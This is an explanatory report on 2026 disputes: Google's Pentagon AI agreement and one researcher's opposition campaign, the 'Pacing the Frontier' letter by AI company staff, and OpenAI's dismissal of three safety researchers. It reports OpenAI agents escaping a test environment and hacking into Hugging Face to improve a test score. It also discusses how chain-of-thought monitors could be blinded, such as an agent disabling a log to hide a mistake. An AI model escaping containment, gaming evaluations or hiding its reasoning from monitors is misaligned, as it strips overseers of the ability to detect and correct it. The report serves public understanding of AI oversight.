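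Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. The DeepMind researcher said that the company never announced the agreement internally and that many colleagues did not know about it. In early May, DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union voted on union recognition as a way to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, according to Fortune (2026).

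### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner's essay, published on 15 July 2026, is the most detailed account of how one employee tried to prevent the deal. It gives his version of events, and most of the executives he describes have not given theirs. He also withholds the details of his one long conversation with Dean.

Turner's campaign initially concerned immigration enforcement rather than the military. In January 2026 federal officers killed two people during immigration enforcement, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies responsible. He decided against a mass petition because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He also doubted that Pichai would care if 100 research engineers resigned. He thought a few people whom Google could hardly replace might have more influence, and that Dean, who co-led the Gemini project, might be enough alone.

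In 2018 Dean had also signed a public pledge, with Hassabis and other senior researchers, not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought that anyone who took the pledge seriously would have to leave if Google accepted "all lawful use".

Turner wrote to Dean on 9 February. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, but none of them replied. Dean then agreed to have lunch with him in March.

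After Hegseth's ultimatum, Turner looked for support inside and outside Google. At an AI safety conference in Paris on 25 February, he asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, for a public statement. Russell agreed to try. His organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told attendees that it would poll its members, but by Turner's account it held no poll and issued no statement. Its interim director told Turner that it could not act before Anthropic's deadline, and later that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

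The next day Turner posted a warning about the Pentagon's terms in an internal DeepMind channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart emoji. He understood that Google discouraged organising openly there, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted and asked them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two. The petition was meant to show Dean that colleagues would back him if he confronted Pichai. Several senior employees also told Turner that they would support Dean if he did.

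He did not want the plan to depend on all of them threatening to resign, because Google could break up a group by offering its most valuable members bonuses of, say, $15 million each. Once a few had accepted, the rest could no longer tell who was still willing to leave. Relying on one person as important as Dean avoided this problem.

Managers told Turner throughout March that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use". He did not believe them, and correctly predicted in a memo that Google would accept the term, citing its large government business and its exposure to government antitrust cases.

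### Turner's proposed terms

Turner used holiday time to write a 25-page proposal, expecting that Pichai might answer a general objection with a vague promise. The proposal ruled out profiling of the general public and AI that selects targets without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on drafts.

Dean, as chief scientist, would have appointed a review body to advise on government contracts. Google Cloud would have held two of its seven seats. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Pichai could have overruled it, but Google would have had to disclose this to all its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner also included some demands he was prepared to drop in negotiations, such as a right for the body to appeal to Alphabet's board.

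When Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply to Turner's first message. After a reminder, one of them referred Turner to members of his own team, who seemed enthusiastic but said that Turner would not hear back for months. Google's agreement became public less than four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis.

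Turner's inference that Dean never threatened to resign is weak. He reasons that a threat from someone so valuable would have produced at least one binding restriction. But the Pentagon had just blacklisted a company for insisting on binding restrictions, and Turner accepts that it would have rejected the terms he proposed. He argued that Google could then have walked away. Dean may have privately urged Google to do that, without success.

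Dean left Google on 5 August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that news of his departure broke minutes after Hassabis and Pichai told employees that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become chairman. Turner credited Dean with honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. Dean left more than three months after the agreement, and DeepMind also had the problems listed in Nolan's title.

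Turner also had a safety objection that does not depend on one's view of war. Developers check for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network, and Turner doubted that the military had trained people to do it instead. A model pursuing its own goals would therefore be harder to catch in a place where it could do great damage. Turner hoped the Pentagon would reduce this risk by training its own overseers.

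Google has not replied to his essay point by point. Commenting to the BBC on later resignations, a spokesperson said the company reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI Principles, gives employees dedicated channels for concerns and prohibits retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Outsiders cannot tell what Google's review concluded about this contract, but Turner acknowledged that the company had apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

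### Resignations over military work

When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement. This was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who said management had "lost its moral compass". More people left afterward.

Sofia Liguori, who resigned after three years at DeepMind, told the BBC that Google's push for AI in military operations made her ashamed to work there and led her to question its commitment to ethical principles. Andreas Kirsch objected more to how Google governed the work. He doubted that it could monitor what the US military did with its models, particularly in classified settings, so better monitoring might have answered his objection, though probably not Liguori's.

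The current principles call for human oversight. But Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that if a system recommends targets faster than people can examine them, an officer may formally approve each one without having time to notice errors.

These resignations had little outwardly visible effect on Google. Google had already signed by then, and the employees left separately. Liguori and Kirsch had more effect on a different issue when they disclosed DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism.

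### Why the result differed from Project Maven

Google had given up Maven after more than 4,000 employees signed a petition. Employees told Nolan they had since lost bargaining power because technology companies had cut jobs and expected AI to replace some engineers. Staff had also lost many of the internal forums they used in 2018. The smaller number of signatures in 2026 and the researcher's remark that some colleagues had never heard of the letter both fit this explanation.

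But this applies less to the people Turner was relying on. AI companies still competed fiercely for top researchers, and Turner reports that Pichai tried to persuade Dean to stay in August. These people had leverage over Google, but there is no public evidence that any of them threatened to leave before it signed.

Refusal looked less useful because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could manage without Gemini. But competition cannot be the main difference from 2018, because Google had willing rivals then too, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the Maven work when Google left.

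The political risk had changed much more. Google lost a small contract when it dropped Maven, but Anthropic lost its federal business and had to go to court to defend the rest. Lin had ruled for Anthropic a month before Google signed, but on 8 April the Washington court had refused to suspend the other designation, so Google's lawyers could not assume a judge would protect the company from the same treatment. The Pentagon had also told its AI contractors in January to accept "any lawful use" within 180 days, so Google could not easily wait.

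Fear of punishment does not fully explain Google's actions. Google ignored the DeepMind letter in 2024, when nobody was threatening to blacklist it, and removed its weapons pledge a year before the ultimatum. It had apparently already decided to sell more to armed forces, and the threat made that decision harder to reverse. Fear also does not explain why Google seems to have obtained weaker terms than OpenAI from the same government. Public anger at OpenAI may partly explain the difference. The DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on.

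The product had also changed. Maven was a separate project that engineers could refuse to work on, whereas Gemini is a general-purpose model that Google was already developing for everyone. A researcher who improves its reasoning for students or programmers also improves it for the Pentagon, and she cannot avoid this without stopping work altogether. The abandoned drone bid fits this explanation because it was also a single project with an obvious military purpose, and Google could turn it down without giving up its other government business.

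## The July 2026 letter on slowing AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI progress. Many managers agreed with the signatories, whereas the Google staff who wrote about military contracts had opposed their own managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it the day it appeared.

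### What the signatories asked for

The statement in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a few sentences long. It begins with the possibility that companies will soon automate AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing and training their successors. The signatories thought it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. But they saw a "real risk" that capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society might then need more time. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no way to slow all the leading developers together.

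They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not define "deliberately pace". Anthropic came closest in a statement to CNN, saying it wanted tools to pace the frontier, "including the ability to slow it" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). On that reading, pacing means that governments and developers jointly choose how fast the most advanced AI improves, instead of leaving the speed to competition. A complete pause would be the extreme case.

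The letter names no particular tools. If American and Chinese developers agreed to limit the computing power their AI systems could use to design new models, for example, each side would need technical tools to check what was running in the other's data centres, preferably without seeing trade secrets. Both would also need governance tools to settle who could order a slowdown, what evidence would justify it, and what would happen to a developer that cheated.

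The signatories wanted this effort to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". They probably meant the executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, which led to a voluntary procedure for showing models to the government before release. But checks at release can miss the danger the signatories described, because a company can use a new model to build the next one before it releases either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory who wanted companies to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally. He thought this should come first, followed by ways to verify an international agreement.

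The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter sets no deadline, includes no draft law and specifies no level of capability at which a slowdown should begin. The government could have granted the whole request without delaying any company. Some coverage missed this distinction, including Gold's report, which opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

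### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, made a similar count and compared it with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

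| Company | Signatures in akrolsmir's copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

These shares are rough. Trask searched the letter's web page for each company's name, so he may have counted some mentions that were not signatures. His figure for Google's workforce also appears to cover only DeepMind, although some signatories worked in other parts of Google.

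The total had risen to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about the letter, and later reached 1,386, including 394 people at OpenAI. That is under 4% of OpenAI's staff, based on Trask's estimate of the company's size. Only 15 OpenAI employees signed the September 2024 letter supporting California's SB 1047, which their company opposed. That letter is a better comparison than the November 2023 letter calling for Sam Altman's return, which nearly the whole company signed in very different circumstances.

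Senior people signed at a much higher rate than ordinary staff. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Several signatories had taken part in earlier disputes, among them Jan Leike, Neel Nanda, and William Saunders, who by then worked at Anthropic. Thezvi found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously absent. The list also includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer, so not every signatory had first-hand knowledge of automated research.

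Signing carried little obvious risk for most named signatories at Anthropic, because their chief executive had also signed. Signing took more courage at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg published an essay against this way of thinking on the same day. Many of the anonymous signatures came from Anthropic, so fear of an employer cannot explain all of them. Some people may have wanted to keep their names off a public list.

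### How the letter came about

Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that staff circulated the petition inside the companies before it became public, and that Bloomberg covered it then. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Encode had also worked on SB 53 and on the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) that the organisers had verified the signatories' identities. This makes the anonymous signatures more credible than those on the former OpenAI employees' letter of 2023.

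Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI's researchers, so it is unclear how far the company's managers were involved. Either way, the letter is better understood as a joint request to a third party by employees and some of their employers than as a surprise demand on OpenAI by its staff.

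The letter's careful wording brought together people who disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compared comments that some signatories left on the website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. All three believed that governments should prepare.

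John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher at Google who privately worried about automated research might not have known whether her counterparts at OpenAI felt the same until 28 July, when she could see which of them had signed the letter.

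Common knowledge makes an agreement easier to propose, but keeping it is still risky. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. As with the Pentagon's terms, each company gains by going ahead whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer restraint. To change that, the companies would need a way to detect and penalize cheating, which is why the signatories asked a government for help. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signatory, also pointed to antitrust law, which competitors may violate if they agree among themselves to slow down.

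### The attack on Hugging Face and the companies' positions

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to score better on the test. Most reports presented the letter as a reaction to this attack, although the letter does not mention it.

OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that AI might at some point advance so quickly that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its research on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) showed the need for such tools. It had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Neither company promised in its endorsement to slow its own work.

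Google neither endorsed nor rejected the request, telling Metz and Ghaffary that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society". Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had gone further about two weeks earlier by proposing an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had supported the idea of such a body.

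Meta declined to comment to CNN. In his essay, Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone access to a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. According to Huxiu, he also considered it more dangerous to preach doom and centralise control than to spread the technology. Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, had signed a letter whose premises his chief executive rejected. In his comment on the website, Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for.

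The letter was also in tension with an open letter that AI companies had signed days earlier in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI supported that cause too, but Anthropic did not sign the letter. If capable open-weight models were widespread, a government would find it harder to slow AI research, because it could not recall the models and would have many more developers to monitor. Supporting both letters is consistent only if the tools for pacing can handle these problems. In its endorsement, OpenAI addressed this only by saying it hoped to work alongside "the open-source community".

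### The critics and the signatories' answers

Huxiu reported that some academics and people in the industry suspected the leading companies of wanting new rules because they were losing ground to rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with open-weight ones, and a slowdown would benefit them if it preserved their lead.

Signatories answered that they were asking the government for something companies could not do on their own. They could also have pointed out that a slowdown at the frontier would hurt their employers first and might reduce the value of the employees' own shares, which makes pure self-interest an unlikely motive for them. This argument is a weaker defence of the companies, which got credit for responsibility by endorsing a request that did not yet require anything of them.

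Critics of regulation worried more about China. In June, before the letter, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea of a regulator that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

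His argument works well against slowing down alone, which the signatories also opposed. Developing tools for a joint slowdown is different, since preparing them would not delay the United States. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China. But the letter does not mention China, and its request depends on the Chinese government allowing some form of inspection. If China refused, the American government could use the tools only on its own companies.

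That possibility helps to explain why some people opposed even the preparations. A government that can slow AI research may do so for bad reasons or keep the limits for too long, and thezvi noted that critics were already calling the idea international tyranny. Addressing followers who favour rapid progress, an OpenAI signatory who writes as viemccoy promised to resist a permanent pause and "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". One employee's promise is a weak safeguard. Writing the conditions for starting and ending a slowdown into any agreement would be a better one, but the letter does not specify those conditions.

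Another objection was economic. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on optimism about AI, so even a well-designed slowdown could hurt savers and any government in office.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the letter was too soft. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he objected most sharply to the words "To realize AI's potential", because they presented AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care. He welcomed the admission that society might need time to address "emerging risks", but complained that readers could take the phrase to mean incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while signatories could take it to mean human extinction. He also doubted that security measures or better oversight would help against a system that was rapidly improving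 itself.

Thezvi agreed that "emerging risks" was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. He is probably right about the trade-off. The signatures show that more than a thousand AI workers wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown, but the vague wording makes it impossible to tell how many thought one was urgent or feared a catastrophe. It also makes it easier for a government to claim that it has done what they asked.

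### The September resignations and Amodei's essay

Three signatories resigned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer working on safety, and Josh Engels, a research scientist, publicly resigned from Google DeepMind over the risks of AI.

In Hirschman's terms, they tried voice in July and chose exit in September. Their resignations are stronger evidence of conviction than their signatures. Coxon had signed a letter that his own chief executive supported, but by resigning he gave up unvested shares about two months before Anthropic's stock market listing. Three departures are very few compared with more than 1,300 signatures, though people who shared these fears could reasonably conclude that they would do more good by staying. Recently departed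 employees testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk on 5 October, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the same worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported.

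The essay went beyond the July letter by giving companies something to do themselves. Schulman had wanted this when he signed the letter, hoping that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But evaluators inside a company can only observe and report, so they could supply only some of the evidence that a joint slowdown would need. The decision to slow down would still depend on the second and third steps, which required Anthropic's competitors and several governments to take part. Zuckerberg was not persuaded, and on 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

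### What governments did

The Trump administration was already working on oversight when the letter appeared. Trump's June order was called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Budd, 2026). By early August, the administration had completed the framework the order required and invited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the White House to review it (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*). Under the framework, companies can voluntarily submit models to the government before release.

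The administration had also intervened more forcefully, with few published rules. Earlier that summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. These measures restricted particular products but did not limit the companies' internal use of AI in research, which was the subject of the July letter.

Much of this work was secret. Budd was writing about reports that the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been told to stop publishing its findings. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter from several organisations urging Trump to release the still-confidential framework. Other countries are unlikely to trust limits on the pace of AI development that are based on tests they cannot see.

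Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, but Trump publicly opposed the idea. By 14 September he had dismissed guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported that month. Later in September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, produced the closest thing to the international effort that the signatories wanted. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on the most advanced systems, with the next exchange due by November. Ball had thought these two countries would be enough to begin with. However, the announcement covered only communication between them, while the signatories had asked for tools that could measure and limit AI research.

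Four days later Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It may improve safety within each company, but it gives them no reason to believe that a competitor would slow down. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

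### What the letter caused and what the incidents caused

The idea of pacing predated the letter. In early June, Anthropic had called for the option of a coordinated pause, and Hassabis had proposed his international body in mid-July. The June executive order had set the original deadline of 1 August for the government's framework, so a letter published four days before that date can hardly explain why the administration completed the framework.

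The attack on Hugging Face had its own effects, and officials would have been hearing about the dangers of frontier AI the week the letter came out even if no employee had signed it. Speaking about the attack in a podcast interview on the day of the letter's release, Altman said the world might have to pace AI development. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* noted that Nvidia had formed a coalition on AI safety and cybersecurity the day before, also following the attack. According to mtslive's *7/28*, Altman planned to discuss the attack with senior officials, including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, when he went to Washington that week. On 30 July, ARI published another letter to Trump, which described the attack as the clearest warning anyone could have asked for.

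The attack probably also helped the letter by giving hesitant employees a reason to sign and reporters a reason to cover it. How much it helped is unclear, because the organisers have not said how many people had signed before OpenAI's disclosure.

The letter turned scattered statements into a position that rival companies held in public. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same request within hours of each other, which a security breach at one of them would not have caused by itself. The letter also changed some informed outsiders' expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle advanced AI sensibly, largely because of the letter. When Amodei called for pacing in September, borrowing the letter's title for his own, Altman would have found it awkward to disagree with a request that OpenAI had endorsed six weeks earlier.

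The letter's influence on the talks with China or the White House accord is harder to see. Both came two months later, after further incidents and Amodei's essay, and neither includes the tools the signatories had described. The clearest case of a company slowing down that summer had nothing to do with the letter. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training of its own models. The pause was short, but the signatories had thought competition would prevent a company from slowing down alone.

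## The dismissed OpenAI safety researchers and their letter

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI. Less than three weeks later the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had pushed for that kind of oversight. All three worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI models act as people intend. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they denied. On 8 October they published a letter urging the company to keep Altman's promise, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let safety staff speak openly.

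*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes the three researchers' work. Korbak had come from Anthropic and had tried to find out why OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, were harder to monitor than earlier ones. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another testing organisation. At OpenAI he evaluated models' alignment and took part in the same investigation. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. She co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing", which the July letter popularised.

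### Why monitorability was at stake

Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well people can detect what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's researchers depended on it after the Hugging Face attack, when they read the agents' reasoning to find out what hundreds of the agents had done.

AI companies adopted reasoning models, which write out their steps in this way, because they were better at mathematics and coding. Being able to read the models' thinking was an added benefit. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, called this a "happy coincidence" in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal reconstruction of the dismissals.

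The coincidence could end if companies build models that reason more in internal calculations and less in writing. If an agent switches off a log to hide a mistake, a monitor can see the intention only if the agent writes out its reasons. Otherwise the monitor sees just a command, which may look like routine maintenance. Models that write down less of their reasoning might also be more capable, so a company that refused to build one could fall behind competitors that did.

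Balesni and Korbak had been lead authors on a 2025 paper about this problem, written with Wang and researchers from several leading AI companies. In the summer of 2026, as workers at AI companies discussed more opaque designs, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He told the Journal that he had discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had then shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets.

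Confidentiality rules make an agreement like this awkward to negotiate. Companies can hardly promise to avoid a design without describing it, and a precise description may show a rival what a company is building. Balesni had to decide what to remove from his draft before he shared it, and a colleague responsible for protecting trade secrets might have decided differently.

### From the suspected leak to the dismissals

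On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

According to the Journal's account in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling Greenblatt about the internal designs of its models. On some of the phones, security officers found that the owners had set their chats with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post reproduced in The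 Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The researchers had reason to contact Greenblatt, whom METR had hired as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the two had communicated on OpenAI's own chat system as well as on Signal.

The Journal broke the news of the dismissals on Thursday 1 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives that as the date of the dismissals too, but they probably happened earlier. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) appeared at 3:29 that afternoon, San Francisco time. If OpenAI had dismissed the three at 2 p.m. that day, the Journal would have had only an hour and a half to learn of it, get a statement and publish, and Common Dreams would have had to write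 its own story in the same period. The following week, the researchers and OpenAI both wrote only that it had happened "last week". The most likely date is therefore Wednesday 30 September, though it could have been a day or two earlier.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had "parted ways with three individuals" but did not identify them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information*. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter first gave the names to the Journal. The researchers confirmed the names in their letter a week later.

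### The two accounts

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | An investigation found that all three had broken clear policies, more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved the app, but its use was not the only reason | OpenAI leaders cited disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice |
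| Outside evaluators | The violations went beyond work with an evaluation group | OpenAI told Korbak that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and told Balesni that he talked too much to safety organisations |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI told Wang that repeated access was the reason; she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
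| The Information's story | OpenAI has not publicly named a source for it | None of them was the source |
| Motive | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Korbak believes that he lost his job for warning about monitorability; Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext |

The two sides agree that Korbak and Balesni used Signal and that Wang could read an executive's email. The three say they received nothing in writing when OpenAI dismissed them, so what it told them is known only from their own accounts. OpenAI has not disclosed what information they mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke.

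The disappearing messages make the central allegation hard to settle. OpenAI could not read what the researchers had deleted, so it may have lost trust in them without proof of a leak, and the researchers cannot use those messages to show that they kept the company's secrets. Greenblatt told the Journal that he had not leaked confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI's statements also leave Korbak's case unclear. On 1 October it told the news agency AFP that the violations included work involving an external evaluation organisation. It later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Contact with METR could have been one violation among several. In that case, if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI withheld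 the other reasons from him.

Wang's case is even harder to understand. She said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. If the access was not the problem, the company may have objected to something it believes she did with an email, but it hasn't said so publicly. Wang said she did not share the email she opened. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared "board-level memo" and says that OpenAI never raised this with the three.

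The timing fits both explanations of OpenAI's motive. All three had written about AI risk on X in September. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed them about three weeks later, but its leak investigation ran during the same weeks.

Public advocacy alone seems an unlikely reason for the dismissals, since hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter and the company had endorsed it. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI was less forgiving of staff who pressed for outsiders to have more access. The Journal reported friction inside the company over METR's investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get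 enough access. A comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work would help test this suspicion, but none is public.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. It has fair reasons to say little in public, because describing the information could disclose it again. These reasons do not explain why it did not give the researchers themselves a written account, which Balesni publicly invited it to provide.

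### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and told these bodies that they had "oversight responsibility for safety". The letter did not address the board as a whole, although some outlets described it as a letter to the board. The Safety and Security Committee was a sensible choice because it can halt a model's release. The researchers did not ask for their jobs back.

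They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and afraid to work with outside experts as before. They argued that everyone at OpenAI had to guess "where the line is" if conduct that had recently been normal could now lead to sudden dismissal. Employees who have to guess will probably avoid some conversations that the rules allow. This would be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, as long as the remaining staff did not know them.

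The evidence that staff were afraid is second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they feared talking to third parties and raising safety concerns. He had an interest in saying so, but colleagues with those fears would be unlikely to confirm them under their own names.

OpenAI's leaders had seen the letter by Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers posted it. In a memo to staff that Wednesday, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not "terminate employees for raising concerns", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer reply from OpenAI's research leaders, which the company published on 9 October. They wrote that the investigation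 had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described.

The letter's first recommendation was that OpenAI embed outside safety auditors, as it had promised, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to back out. The research leaders answered that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce them within weeks.

The two sides agreed less on monitorability than the memo suggested. The researchers wrote that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, OpenAI and its competitors should not proceed with developments that reduce it further. OpenAI replied that preserving it required "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The researchers' recommendation would require OpenAI to give up a more opaque design immediately, while OpenAI's wording would let it wait until its rivals had agreed to do the same. The researchers also wanted coordination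 across the industry, but they did not make OpenAI's restraint depend on it.

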